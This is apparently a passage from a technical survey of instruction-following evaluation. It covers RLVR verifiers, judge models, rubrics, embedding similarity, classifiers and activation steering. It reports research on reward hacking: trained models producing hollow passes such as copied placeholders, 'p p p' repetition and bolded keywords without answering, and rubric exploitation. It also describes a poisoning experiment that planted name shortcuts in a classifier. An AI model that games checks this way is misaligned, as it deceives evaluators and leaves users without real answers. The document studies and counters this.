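The LaTeX codes themselves, rather than worse prose, might have lowered the judge's scores. To check, Lee and colleagues removed the codes and had the judge rate the remaining prose. Scores still dropped by 10.1 points for writing directly in LaTeX and 2.5 points for converting to it later. The codes therefore explain about 3.6 points of each original drop, and most of the drop from writing directly in LaTeX came from worse prose. An evaluator could use the same method with IFBench by removing emojis or unusual bullet markers before the judge rates a response.

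How much a required format lowers scores depends on the model. On the reasoning tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing on average, and sometimes gained, when the prompt specified a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) similarly found that the same prompting technique can be harmless for strong models but severely harmful for weaker ones. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that some of the losses in earlier studies had other causes.

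Software can also force a model to follow a format by blocking any token that would break it. Across the models with downloadable weights, Lee and colleagues found that this raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% when the models answered freely. A check on the format alone would have shown a large improvement, although the answers were no more accurate.

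GPT-5.4 nano did much worse than this on math problems when the software forced it to use XML, another format for structured data. It sometimes wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the space for the answer, and its accuracy fell to 29.5%. An older model, GPT-5 nano, got 86.7% with the same prompt and forced format, so a model could meet the constraint and still solve most of the problems.

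## What happens when a model is trained to pass the check

A verifier that accepts hollow passes gives misleading test scores. When developers use it as a reward, it also changes how the model behaves, because RLVR makes passing responses more likely, including the hollow ones.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR. The developers applied it to math problems and to 14,973 prompts that combined a request with constraints of the types in IFEval. Training maximizes the average of this quantity over the model's responses:

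v(prompt, response) − β × KL

The verifier's reward, v, is 10 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. KL measures how far the model has moved from the version before training, and β sets the penalty for moving. For a math problem, the verifier compares the final answer with the correct one, so a pass usually means the model did what the user asked. But for a constraint, any response that meets it earns 10, whether or not it answers the request.

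Training can make hollow passes more common because a hollow pass brings the same reward as a genuine one and is often easier to produce. Suppose a user wants an explanation in which no word appears more than five times, and the reward is 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 30% of a model's full explanations pass and 90% of its one-word replies do, full explanations average a reward of 3 and one-word replies average 9, so training shifts the model toward one-word replies. If the constraint is a minimum length, the easiest way to pass may be to repeat a phrase.

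Results from Yoon and colleagues fit this account. In their training experiments, quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which the models had satisfied least often before training. Satisfaction rates also rose most on these constraints, and the responses became much shorter.

*Tülu 3* reports that lowering β let the model move further from its starting point, and its average score across benchmarks usually fell. The paper calls this overoptimization and gives examples from prompts with constraints. To limit it, the developers tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and kept a version that did well on both math and IFEval. Some runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The released version scored 82.4%, up from 81.1% before RLVR.

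### More constraints and larger losses

Pyatkin and colleagues started from the same model and trained it much more heavily on constraints. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, many with several constraints each. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Each constraint check a response passed added to its reward, and the update favored responses that scored above the average for their prompt.

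| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and it corrects for length. Its prompts resemble ordinary requests, so the fall of 12.2 points suggests that training on verifiers alone made answers less useful even without an added test constraint. Scores on a math test and a knowledge test fell by only 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the model had kept most of its knowledge.

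One prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more a day for every yuan it took off the price. The user asks which reduction gives the highest daily profit. The reply must also have at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted sections. The answer, which takes a few lines of algebra, is a reduction of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. The overoptimized model repeats the five required words in bold many times, without doing any algebra or giving an answer.

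Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses from before and after training, again without showing it the constraints. It rated the earlier responses higher on both IFEval and IFBench, although the later ones passed the check more often. Part of the difference may be unavoidable when a response has to meet a difficult constraint.

To reduce the problem, they added a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If V is the verifier's reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

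- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or below
- V if V is 0 or below

The threshold of 7 is about the average score. On a prompt where a pass has V = 1, a good answer that passes gets 2, a hollow pass gets 0.5, and a good answer that fails gets 0. The formula ranks good passes above hollow ones, but it also ranks hollow passes above good answers that fail.

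The model trained with this reward lost only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. It gained 5.0 points on IFEval, compared with 11.1 for the verifier-only model, but only 4.5 on IFBench, compared with 19.1. It trained for 1,100 steps, so if the verifier-only model trained for longer, part of the difference comes from the length of training. *Tülu 3* earlier advised against adding a reward model's score because it made math results noisier. A math verifier already checks the answer itself, so a reward model's score adds less there.

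### Requiring a judge to agree

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, give the example of an instruction to write a title for a blog post and put it in double angular brackets, "like <<title>>". A model can pass the verifier by returning `<<title>>`. They observed four patterns of this kind in trained models:

- copying a placeholder, such as "[name]", instead of filling it in
- filling a list with dummy entries
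- reaching a required count by repetition, as in "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

Such strings resemble the ones that programmers write to test a verifier, but here the models produced them as answers.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, IntentCheck, is a judge model that works out what the instruction is for and decides whether the response achieves it. The verdict is 1 or 0, and the reward combines it with the other checks by a logical AND:

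Reward = IntentCheck AND every verifier AND every judged criterion

The judged criteria cover qualities such as style and coherence. IntentCheck should fail the reply `<<title>>`, which then receives a reward of 0, no more than a response that ignored the constraint. Under the mixed reward above, a reply that complied only on the surface still received some reward.

They also built trip wires to measure how often a model takes shortcuts. A trip wire is an instruction that invites a shortcut, together with patterns that reveal whether the model took it. A program searches each reply for the patterns:

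Macro Hack Rate = (trip-wire instructions whose reply matches at least one pattern) ÷ (all trip-wire instructions)

If 5 of 50 replies match, the rate is 10%. A reply that matches two patterns counts once. The reward does not include the trip wires. If it did, a model could learn to avoid the listed patterns while taking other shortcuts.

IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When verifiers were the only reward, the hack rate peaked at about 66%. Without IntentCheck, a model with a high hack rate reached 90.0% on IFEval, while the best of the finished models scored 87.43%. Choosing between these two by IFEval score would therefore favor the model that took more shortcuts.

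Without IntentCheck, the hack rate stayed high even when training included a KL penalty. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced hacking almost as well as one with 32 billion. However, when the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own training, its average score on 12 general benchmarks fell by 2.25 points, whereas it rose by 0.23 points with the larger judge.

The Macro Hack Rate covers only shortcuts listed in advance. For example, the reply "config" to a request to explain a Python function matches none of the four patterns. A rate of 7.60% therefore doesn't mean the other 92.40% of replies genuinely complied.

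### How much of the loss was avoidable

OLMo 3, another open model family, includes models from before and after RLVR. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs on IFBench. In each pair, the model after RLVR satisfied more constraints but wrote lower-quality responses. The same stage of training included other tasks, so these pairs can't show that the verifiers caused the drop in quality.

Yoon and colleagues then trained models using only verifiers as the reward. They used 95,373 prompts and five configurations: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

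On prompts that a model passed both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. This decline can't have been necessary to meet the constraints, because the model was already passing without it. On prompts that the model failed before training but passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, and part of that decline may have been unavoidable.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found similar behavior when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints Pyatkin and colleagues released for training. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and the median response to a separate set of prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was 18 words. Some responses contained only the words the constraints required, and later ones included empty section headings and long repetitions of a phrase.

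Shorter responses aren't always worse. *SciIF* (2026) describes a model whose gains on IFEval after RLVR came mostly from constraints that penalize extra text, such as word limits and banned keywords. The paper reports that the model often stopped early and compressed its answer while still doing the task. Chat models tend to add introductions and offers of further help, and leaving these out is an improvement when the user has set a word limit. A drop in length is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove that the model is hacking the check.

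Developers still train models against verifiers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 1,400 training steps on constraints like those in IFEval and IFBench, with no KL penalty. It explains the choice of verifiers over a learned reward model as a way to avoid reward hacking on long reasoning. Persuasive reasoning can't change a word count, but that only keeps the check accurate.

### What the verifier's reward leaves out

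Yoon and colleagues explain the loss of quality with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. The probability of a response given both is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) ÷ p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest value of:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first part concerns whether the response meets the constraint, and the verifier is a proxy for it. The second part, which the verifier doesn't measure, is how likely the response is as a reply to the request alone. A model asked only to define four musical terms would rarely reply with just the terms, so a bare list scores low on the second part.

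To estimate the second part, Yoon and colleagues remove the constraint from the request and give it to the model as it was before training. They then average the log probabilities this model assigns to the tokens of the response. One prompt asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The original model's response averaged −1.25, a typical token probability of about 29%. The short response from a model trained on verifiers averaged −5.05, or about 0.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the original model's response 5 and the trained model's response 2.

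Yoon and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding a bonus for high likelihood when training Qwen3-1.7B, but the model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71.3% to 17.7%.

Repetition raises the bonus because the bonus depends on the average log-likelihood per token. After a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so its tokens have log-likelihoods near zero and raise the average. For example, if a response has 20 tokens that average −1.5 and then adds 180 repeated tokens that average −0.05, its overall average rises from −1.5 to −0.195. Bayes' rule uses the total, which falls from −30 to −39 when the repetition is added. But a reward based on the total would favor very short responses, because every extra token lowers it.

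Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one to the request alone. The average log-likelihood of each, measured as a reply to the request alone, gives a lower and an upper bound. During training, each new response gets one of three rewards:

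| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Verifier's reward |
| Between the bounds | Verifier's reward, plus 0.1 if that reward is above 0 |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

The lower bound reflects how well the original model answered while trying to meet the constraint, so a response below it may neglect the request. The upper bound reflects an ordinary answer with no constraint. A response more predictable than that may be repetitive, and it gets no bonus. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, no response gets the bonus.

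The results for Qwen3-1.7B show that both bounds are necessary.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
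| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, less than half the gain from training on verifiers alone. Response quality barely changed, at 4.59. On three benchmarks that grade responses against lists of criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on verifiers alone did so in 14.

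CALIF does more than limit how much training changes the model, which alone could have explained its smaller gain and lesser damage. Yoon and colleagues tested this by strengthening the KL penalty in ordinary RLVR until Qwen3-1.7B recovered its original quality of 3.98. Constraint satisfaction was then only 23.00%, compared with 28.78% for CALIF at about the same quality.

Another experiment replaced CALIF's likelihood bonus with a bonus for responses that a judge model rated above average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, response quality was higher than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23 for Tülu 3 8B, and 5.32 against 4.95 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning), but constraint satisfaction was lower (26.89% against 29.78%, and 41.00% against 43.33%). The judge used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation, which probably helped the quality scores of the models trained with it. In another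 version, the model judged itself. Of the 11 measures, which include the lists of criteria, CALIF beat both versions on 10 for Tülu 3 8B and on 7 for Qwen3-4B.

### When the reward is a list of criteria

Another approach is to specify what the answer should contain and reward that too, using a rubric of separate criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. Goldstein and colleagues combine such criteria with verifiers in their training data. One prompt asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must trace the event's origins, discuss its significance, use "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the word count, and a judge checks the content.

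Qwen2.5-7B's responses did not get shorter when it was trained on these prompts. They also did not get shorter in a version with IFEval-style prompts. This makes it more likely that the content criteria prevented the collapse, rather than the new layout. However, the topics also differed from those in the earlier training data. The judge's F1 score against human annotations was only 0.73, where 1 is perfect (F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken passes).

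Models can also hack a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term linguistic reward hacking for responses that meet a criterion's literal wording but not its meaning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this came from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

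Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not mark it as met at the previous test. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

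The judge made three kinds of mistakes. In 36.0% of them, it gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response implied but never stated. In the other 29.4%, it gave credit for something related to the criterion but less specific or different. For example, a judge might accept "discuss your medicines with a doctor" when the criterion requires a warning against a particular combination of drugs. This resembles a keyword check that accepts any mention of the topic.

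A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

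Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for containing something. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check correctness or the absence of something. Over training, responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Verifiers, by contrast, had usually made responses shorter, because a short response breaks fewer rules about form.

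This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. The judges without a rubric may also be biased, although all three agreed on the direction of the changes. Giving errors more weight in the rubric would test the explanation directly.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled the cause of the reward hacking by putting the flaw into the reward themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as specific words, a particular format or praise for its own answer. On instruction-following prompts, the model began to exploit the bonus for specific words at about step 116, the format bonus at step 301 and the self-praise bonus at step 478.

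The timing depended on how often the feature already appeared in good responses. Early in training, the favored words were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was less common in successful ones. Ordinary training therefore helped make the words more common before the model had learned to exploit them. The words were also easy to include. When asked, Qwen3-4B included them in all 300 trials, while it produced the format 66% of the time.

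Training without a bonus raised the model's strict IFBench score from 31.7% to 33.3%. Training with the bonus for specific words lowered it to 27.3%, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7%. A real judge's biases may be weaker than a bonus of 0.5, so these figures don't establish how often such drops happen in practice.

Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so that the model doesn't train on the same list each time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. In their experiments, this gap stopped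 closing within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

### Comparing the remedies

No study has compared all these remedies on the same model. In practice, they differ mainly in what each adds to training and which problems it leaves unsolved.

| Remedy | Added work during training | What it protects | How a model could exploit it |
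|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Little, apart from testing saved versions | The original model's behavior, good and bad | A hollow pass still earns full reward, so more training can bring it back |
| Bonus from a reward model | Scoring each response with a second model | General answer quality | Using a style that the reward model overrates |
| IntentCheck | A judge model's verdict on each response | The purpose of the instruction | Appearing to achieve the purpose well enough to convince the judge |
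| CALIF | At most one extra pass through the original model per response | Resemblance to the original model's answers | Writing fluent text that is wrong or evasive |
| Content criteria | Writing criteria for each prompt, then judging each response | The content on the list | Mentioning every item at length, with errors that no criterion covers |

CALIF suits a developer with little computing power to spare, because RLVR with a KL penalty already keeps a copy of the original model. But it depends on the original model answering requests well, and it can't be used to distinguish a true statement from an equally likely false one. When accuracy matters, a judge or a set of content criteria is worth the extra resources, as long as the criteria penalize errors as well as omissions.

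Unlike the two bonuses, IntentCheck gives a hollow pass no reward if the judge recognizes it. With CALIF, a hollow pass below the lower bound still gets the verifier's full reward, only 0.1 less than a good answer that passes. But because IntentCheck requires both the verifier and the judge to accept a response, one mistaken rejection by the judge removes the whole reward from a good response.

A model trained to pass a check needs to be tested with a measure that played no part in its training. Goldstein and colleagues use the same scoring function for their training reward and their benchmark. Training on their data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on that benchmark from 42.3% to 82.2%, but its scores on two outside benchmarks that also judge content rose by only 0.9 and 0.3 points.

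## Comparing meaning with similarity scores and classifiers

Similarity scores and attribute classifiers both take some account of meaning and cost less to run than a large judge model. A similarity score compares the response with another text, while an attribute classifier gives the response a label, such as "positive" or "Spanish".

### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Texts with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is to treat them as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

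cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A single embedding for a whole text can blur its details. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare individual tokens instead. A language model such as BERT gives each token an embedding that also depends on the words around it. The method then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

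Recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any token in the response

Precision = average, over the response's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any token in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low recall suggests that the response leaves something out, and low precision suggests that it adds something.

Suppose the reference is "people like foreign cars", an example from Zhang and colleagues. The paraphrase "consumers prefer imported vehicles" shares no words with it, so its ROUGE score is zero. The table uses invented similarities to show how BERTScore might rate this paraphrase and a sentence with the opposite meaning.

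| Token in the reference | Best match in "consumers prefer imported vehicles" | Best match in "people dislike foreign cars" |
|---|---|---|
| people | consumers, 0.80 | people, 0.96 |
| like | prefer, 0.85 | dislike, 0.80 |
| foreign | imported, 0.85 | foreign, 0.97 |
| cars | vehicles, 0.90 | cars, 0.95 |
| **Recall** | **0.85** | **0.92** |

The paraphrase scores well, as it should, but the opposite scores even higher. Only one of its four words has changed, and the new word is closely related to the old one.

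BERTScore is still a clear improvement on counting shared words. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with human ratings of individual German-to-English translations, its rank correlation was 0.550, against 0.415 for BLEU, an older n-gram measure. They also tested pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings. BERTScore ranked a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, against 53% for BLEU and 50% for guessing.

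Raw BERTScores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences can have high scores. A score of 0.86 doesn't mean that a response has kept 86% of the meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (score − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.86 becomes 0.30.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The program raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.60. Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" gave a similarity of 0.9608, so the program accepted the new version. It accepted all 56 altered instructions tested.

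A stricter cutoff would not have helped much, because the scores overlapped. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. Even a cutoff chosen to suit the test data had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Changing one word can reverse an instruction, but restating it often changes most of the words, so similarity scores that depend heavily on wording will often rate the reversal as closer to the original. In another set of examples, Frias found that reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "may" changed to "may very well", and negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity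 to 0.98.

The program Frias tested did worse on changed quantities or units and on weakened instructions than on negation. In the two sets of instructions, a faithful rewrite scored higher than a negated instruction 43% and 44% of the time. It scored higher than an instruction with a changed quantity or unit only 16% and 7% of the time, and higher than one weakened from "must" to "should" 0% and 12.5% of the time.

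Embeddings do contain some of the missing information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original text, the two best of nine embedding setups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But the best cutoff depended on how much wording the texts shared, and one of these two setups did no better than guessing when it replaced the program's original setup. The study is small and covers only one deployed system, so the percentages are rough. Evaluators would need to test their own setup on similar pairs before relying on it.

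### Classifiers for a single attribute

A classifier takes one text and estimates the probability of each label it has learned, so it needs no reference. Researchers usually report the share of outputs with the requested label:

Control effectiveness = (outputs that the classifier gives the requested label) ÷ (all outputs)

A high score means that the outputs resemble the classifier's training examples for that label. People might label the outputs differently, and so might another classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 systems on shared prompts and scored them with three sentiment classifiers and three topic classifiers. Most results were worse than the systems' developers had reported. For GeDi, one of the systems, the three sentiment classifiers averaged 91.22%, but a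 majority vote gave 97.4%, so one classifier must often have disagreed with the other two.

When a signal asks for two attributes, such as positive sentiment and the topic of sport, Lorandi and Belz also count the outputs that have both. This is similar to prompt-level accuracy, which counts only the prompts whose constraints all pass.

Most classifiers must choose a label even when none makes sense. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied a control method that often produced nonsense when asked for reviews with a given sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. On a test that always requested a negative review of American food, labeled male and in the present tense, the benchmark's classifiers gave the nonsense an average accuracy of 64.16%. They tended to label nonsense as negative, male and present, which matched three of the four requested labels. On a test with 39 different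 combinations, accuracy fell to 41.27%, close to the 42.5% expected by chance. A test should therefore request every label, and an evaluator should read some of the outputs.

### Words that give the label away

A classifier that relies on particular words has the same weakness as a keyword check, except that nobody has written down the keywords. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created this problem deliberately. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained a version of GPT-2 to classify reviews. The altered reviews made up only 0.3% of the training reviews.

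The trained classifier labeled 84% of positive test reviews correctly. When the researchers replaced the actor's name in each review with the one from the negative training reviews, accuracy fell to 54%, although the opinions were the same. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the classifier mislabeled every review with a misleading name. The researchers traced the effect to parts of the network that pushed the prediction toward a label as soon as they processed the name, before the rest of the review.

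This experiment shows that a few words can override the rest of a text, but not how often this happens in classifiers that people use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for such patterns in existing training data. They used a language model to remove each pattern from examples while keeping the meaning, then measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. They tested inference classifiers, which predict whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A classifier based on BERT relied on 9 of 10 suspected patterns, and one based on RoBERTa, a related model, relied on 6. The patterns included negation words and how much wording the sentences shared. The same method found no such patterns in sentiment classifiers, so this fault may not affect every classifier.

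These results matter because an inference classifier is a natural thing to try on the drug example, where the two instructions contradict each other. The one Frias tried ranked faithful rewrites above altered instructions 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% on a separately written set. A classifier that has learned to associate "never" with contradiction may handle simple negations but miss a changed dose.

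An evaluator can adapt the method to a model's outputs. If the model has to write positive reviews, the evaluator can replace words like "wonderful" with plainer ones without changing the opinion, then run the classifier again. If many labels change, the original score depended largely on vocabulary.

### Checking that only the target changed

Activation steering should change one attribute and leave the rest of the response alone. Researchers often test the first part with a classifier and the second with a similarity score. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), for example, used a sentiment classifier to measure the target attribute and cosine similarity between the prompt and its continuation to measure relevance. Both measures are necessary because if steering has no effect, the steered and unsteered outputs are identical and get a perfect similarity score.

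Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish. Counting Chinese characters was enough to detect a switch to or from Chinese, and a language classifier distinguished English from Spanish. To check whether steering preserved meaning, Srivastav compared steered and unsteered outputs using BERTScore. A judge model also rated 800 pairs with no indication of which response was steered.

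BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.666 with the judge's ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. This made it useful for finding broad differences, but it often ranked individual pairs differently from the judge. Srivastav concluded that responses could still score as similar when important facts or the intent had changed.

Eighteen successful switches from Chinese to English had an average BERTScore of 0.924, above the overall average of 0.864, yet the judge found that only 13 of them kept the original facts. In one example from the study, a model's unsteered Chinese response correctly stated that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering, the model wrote in English that Dylan "was never awarded" the prize, a response that would pass a language check despite the factual error.

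Stronger steering caused a more obvious failure. On 200 science questions, it made one model write in Chinese every time, but none of the responses contained a valid answer. With moderate steering, the model wrote in Chinese 98% of the time and answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, down from 92.0% without steering. Much of this drop came from responses in the wrong format.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, found a similar gap when they steered tense and aspect (whether an action is complete or ongoing, for example). They used classifiers that read the grammar from a model's activations. Their four main metrics were:

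- the share of outputs with the requested tense or aspect
- the share of broken outputs, which lacked a verb or were very repetitive
- the share that had the requested property and weren't broken
- the share that also kept the other grammatical property unchanged

On prompts that asked for any sentence, steering produced the requested tense without breaking the output 94% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Qwen-2.5-7B. But the topic often changed too, which none of the four metrics measures. For example, Llama wrote about a new policy on background checks when asked for one sentence, but about a sunny wedding when steered toward the past tense.

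The request allowed any sentence, so the change of topic doesn't violate it, but it shows that steering affected more than tense. In another task, the model had to repeat "He has thought about this." Steered toward the past, it wrote "He had not thought about anything else." The tense is right, but the meaning has changed.

Klerings and colleagues then used BERTScore to compare successfully steered outputs with unsteered ones. The average score was 0.56 for open-ended sentences, 0.69 for repetition, and 0.77 for a task that required changing a sentence's tense or aspect. This revealed the shift that the main metrics had missed. However, changing the tense as requested also changes the wording, so the score combines wanted and unwanted changes. A better reference for the repetition example would be "He had thought about this", which already has the new tense.

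### Which signals these measures suit

Classifiers are best suited to checking which language a response is in, because almost every sentence gives evidence of it and a few stray words matter little. They also suit topic and overall sentiment if several classifiers agree and someone has checked for tell-tale words. For instructions to preserve content, such as "make this friendlier but keep the message", similarity scores can help find responses that have drifted far from the original. Low-scoring responses are worth reading, but facts may also have changed in high-scoring ones.

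Neither similarity scores nor classifiers suit a signal that depends on a small part of the text. Suppose a shop tells a model to offer refunds only within 30 days and never on sale items. A reply that offers them within 90 days, or includes sale items, would have nearly the same words as a correct reply, and the same topic and polite tone. A program can check the number if it always appears in a predictable place, but checking the condition and the exclusion usually requires a person or a judge model.

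Frias recommends testing a similarity check on two kinds of text pairs before using it. The first kind shares most of its wording but requires different actions, and the second requires the same action in different words. For the shop, the first pair could be "refund within 30 days" and "refund within 90 days", and the second could be "refund within 30 days" and "customers have a month to get their money back". If the first pair scores higher than the second, the check can't enforce the refund policy.

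## Grading compliance with another model

A judge model can notice when a reply breaks the shop's refund policy, but its reliability depends partly on the question the evaluator asks. Suppose a parent gives a model this instruction: "Plan three vegetarian dinners for my daughter, who is allergic to peanuts. Each should take less than 30 minutes. Add a shopping list." A judge can grade the response in four ways.

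| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | The instruction and one response | A number, such as 7 out of 10 |
| Choice between two | The instruction and two responses | The better response |
| Checklist in one pass | The instruction, one response and all the criteria | Yes or no for every criterion |
| One judgment per item | The instruction, one response and one criterion | Yes or no, with a new call for each criterion |

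An overall score can hide a serious failure. A plan with clear recipes might still get 7 out of 10 even if it includes a peanut sauce. Choosing between two responses helps compare models, but it doesn't show whether either plan is safe. The last two formats use a rubric, so they show which criteria the response failed. In any format, the judge can also receive a reference answer, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of judge models.

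People agree with each other more when they grade separate criteria than when they give one overall score. In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions about each requirement. The researchers used each set of grades to determine which of two models did better on an instruction, or whether they tied. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions. Part of the improvement may come from practice, because the experts already knew the responses when they reached the questions.

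### Writing the rubric

Separate criteria help only if each one asks about the right thing. Here are three poor items for the dinner plan, with repairs.

| Poor item | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The response refers to the user's allergy | Rewards a mention | Every dish is safe for the allergy |
| The dinners are quick and vegetarian | Combines two requirements | Two items, one for the time each dinner takes and one for meat and fish |
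| The shopping list is helpful | Leaves the standard unclear | The list includes every ingredient in the three recipes |

The first item has the same flaw as the search for "budget" in the concert plan. The item passes a plan that mentions the allergy and then recommends tofu in peanut sauce. A judge would be right to mark it as met, so a better judge wouldn't help. The repaired item makes the judge check every dish's ingredients. A short note can settle likely doubts, for example that satay sauce usually contains peanuts and coconut milk doesn't.

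The third item resembles a question in InFoBench about whether a questionnaire is "helpful for hotel guests to write hotel reviews". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get people to agree on what "helpful" means. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria they took from existing rubrics as ambiguous or impossible to verify. For example, no grader can check that a report has the "most up-to-date" information if the rubric doesn't specify a date or source.

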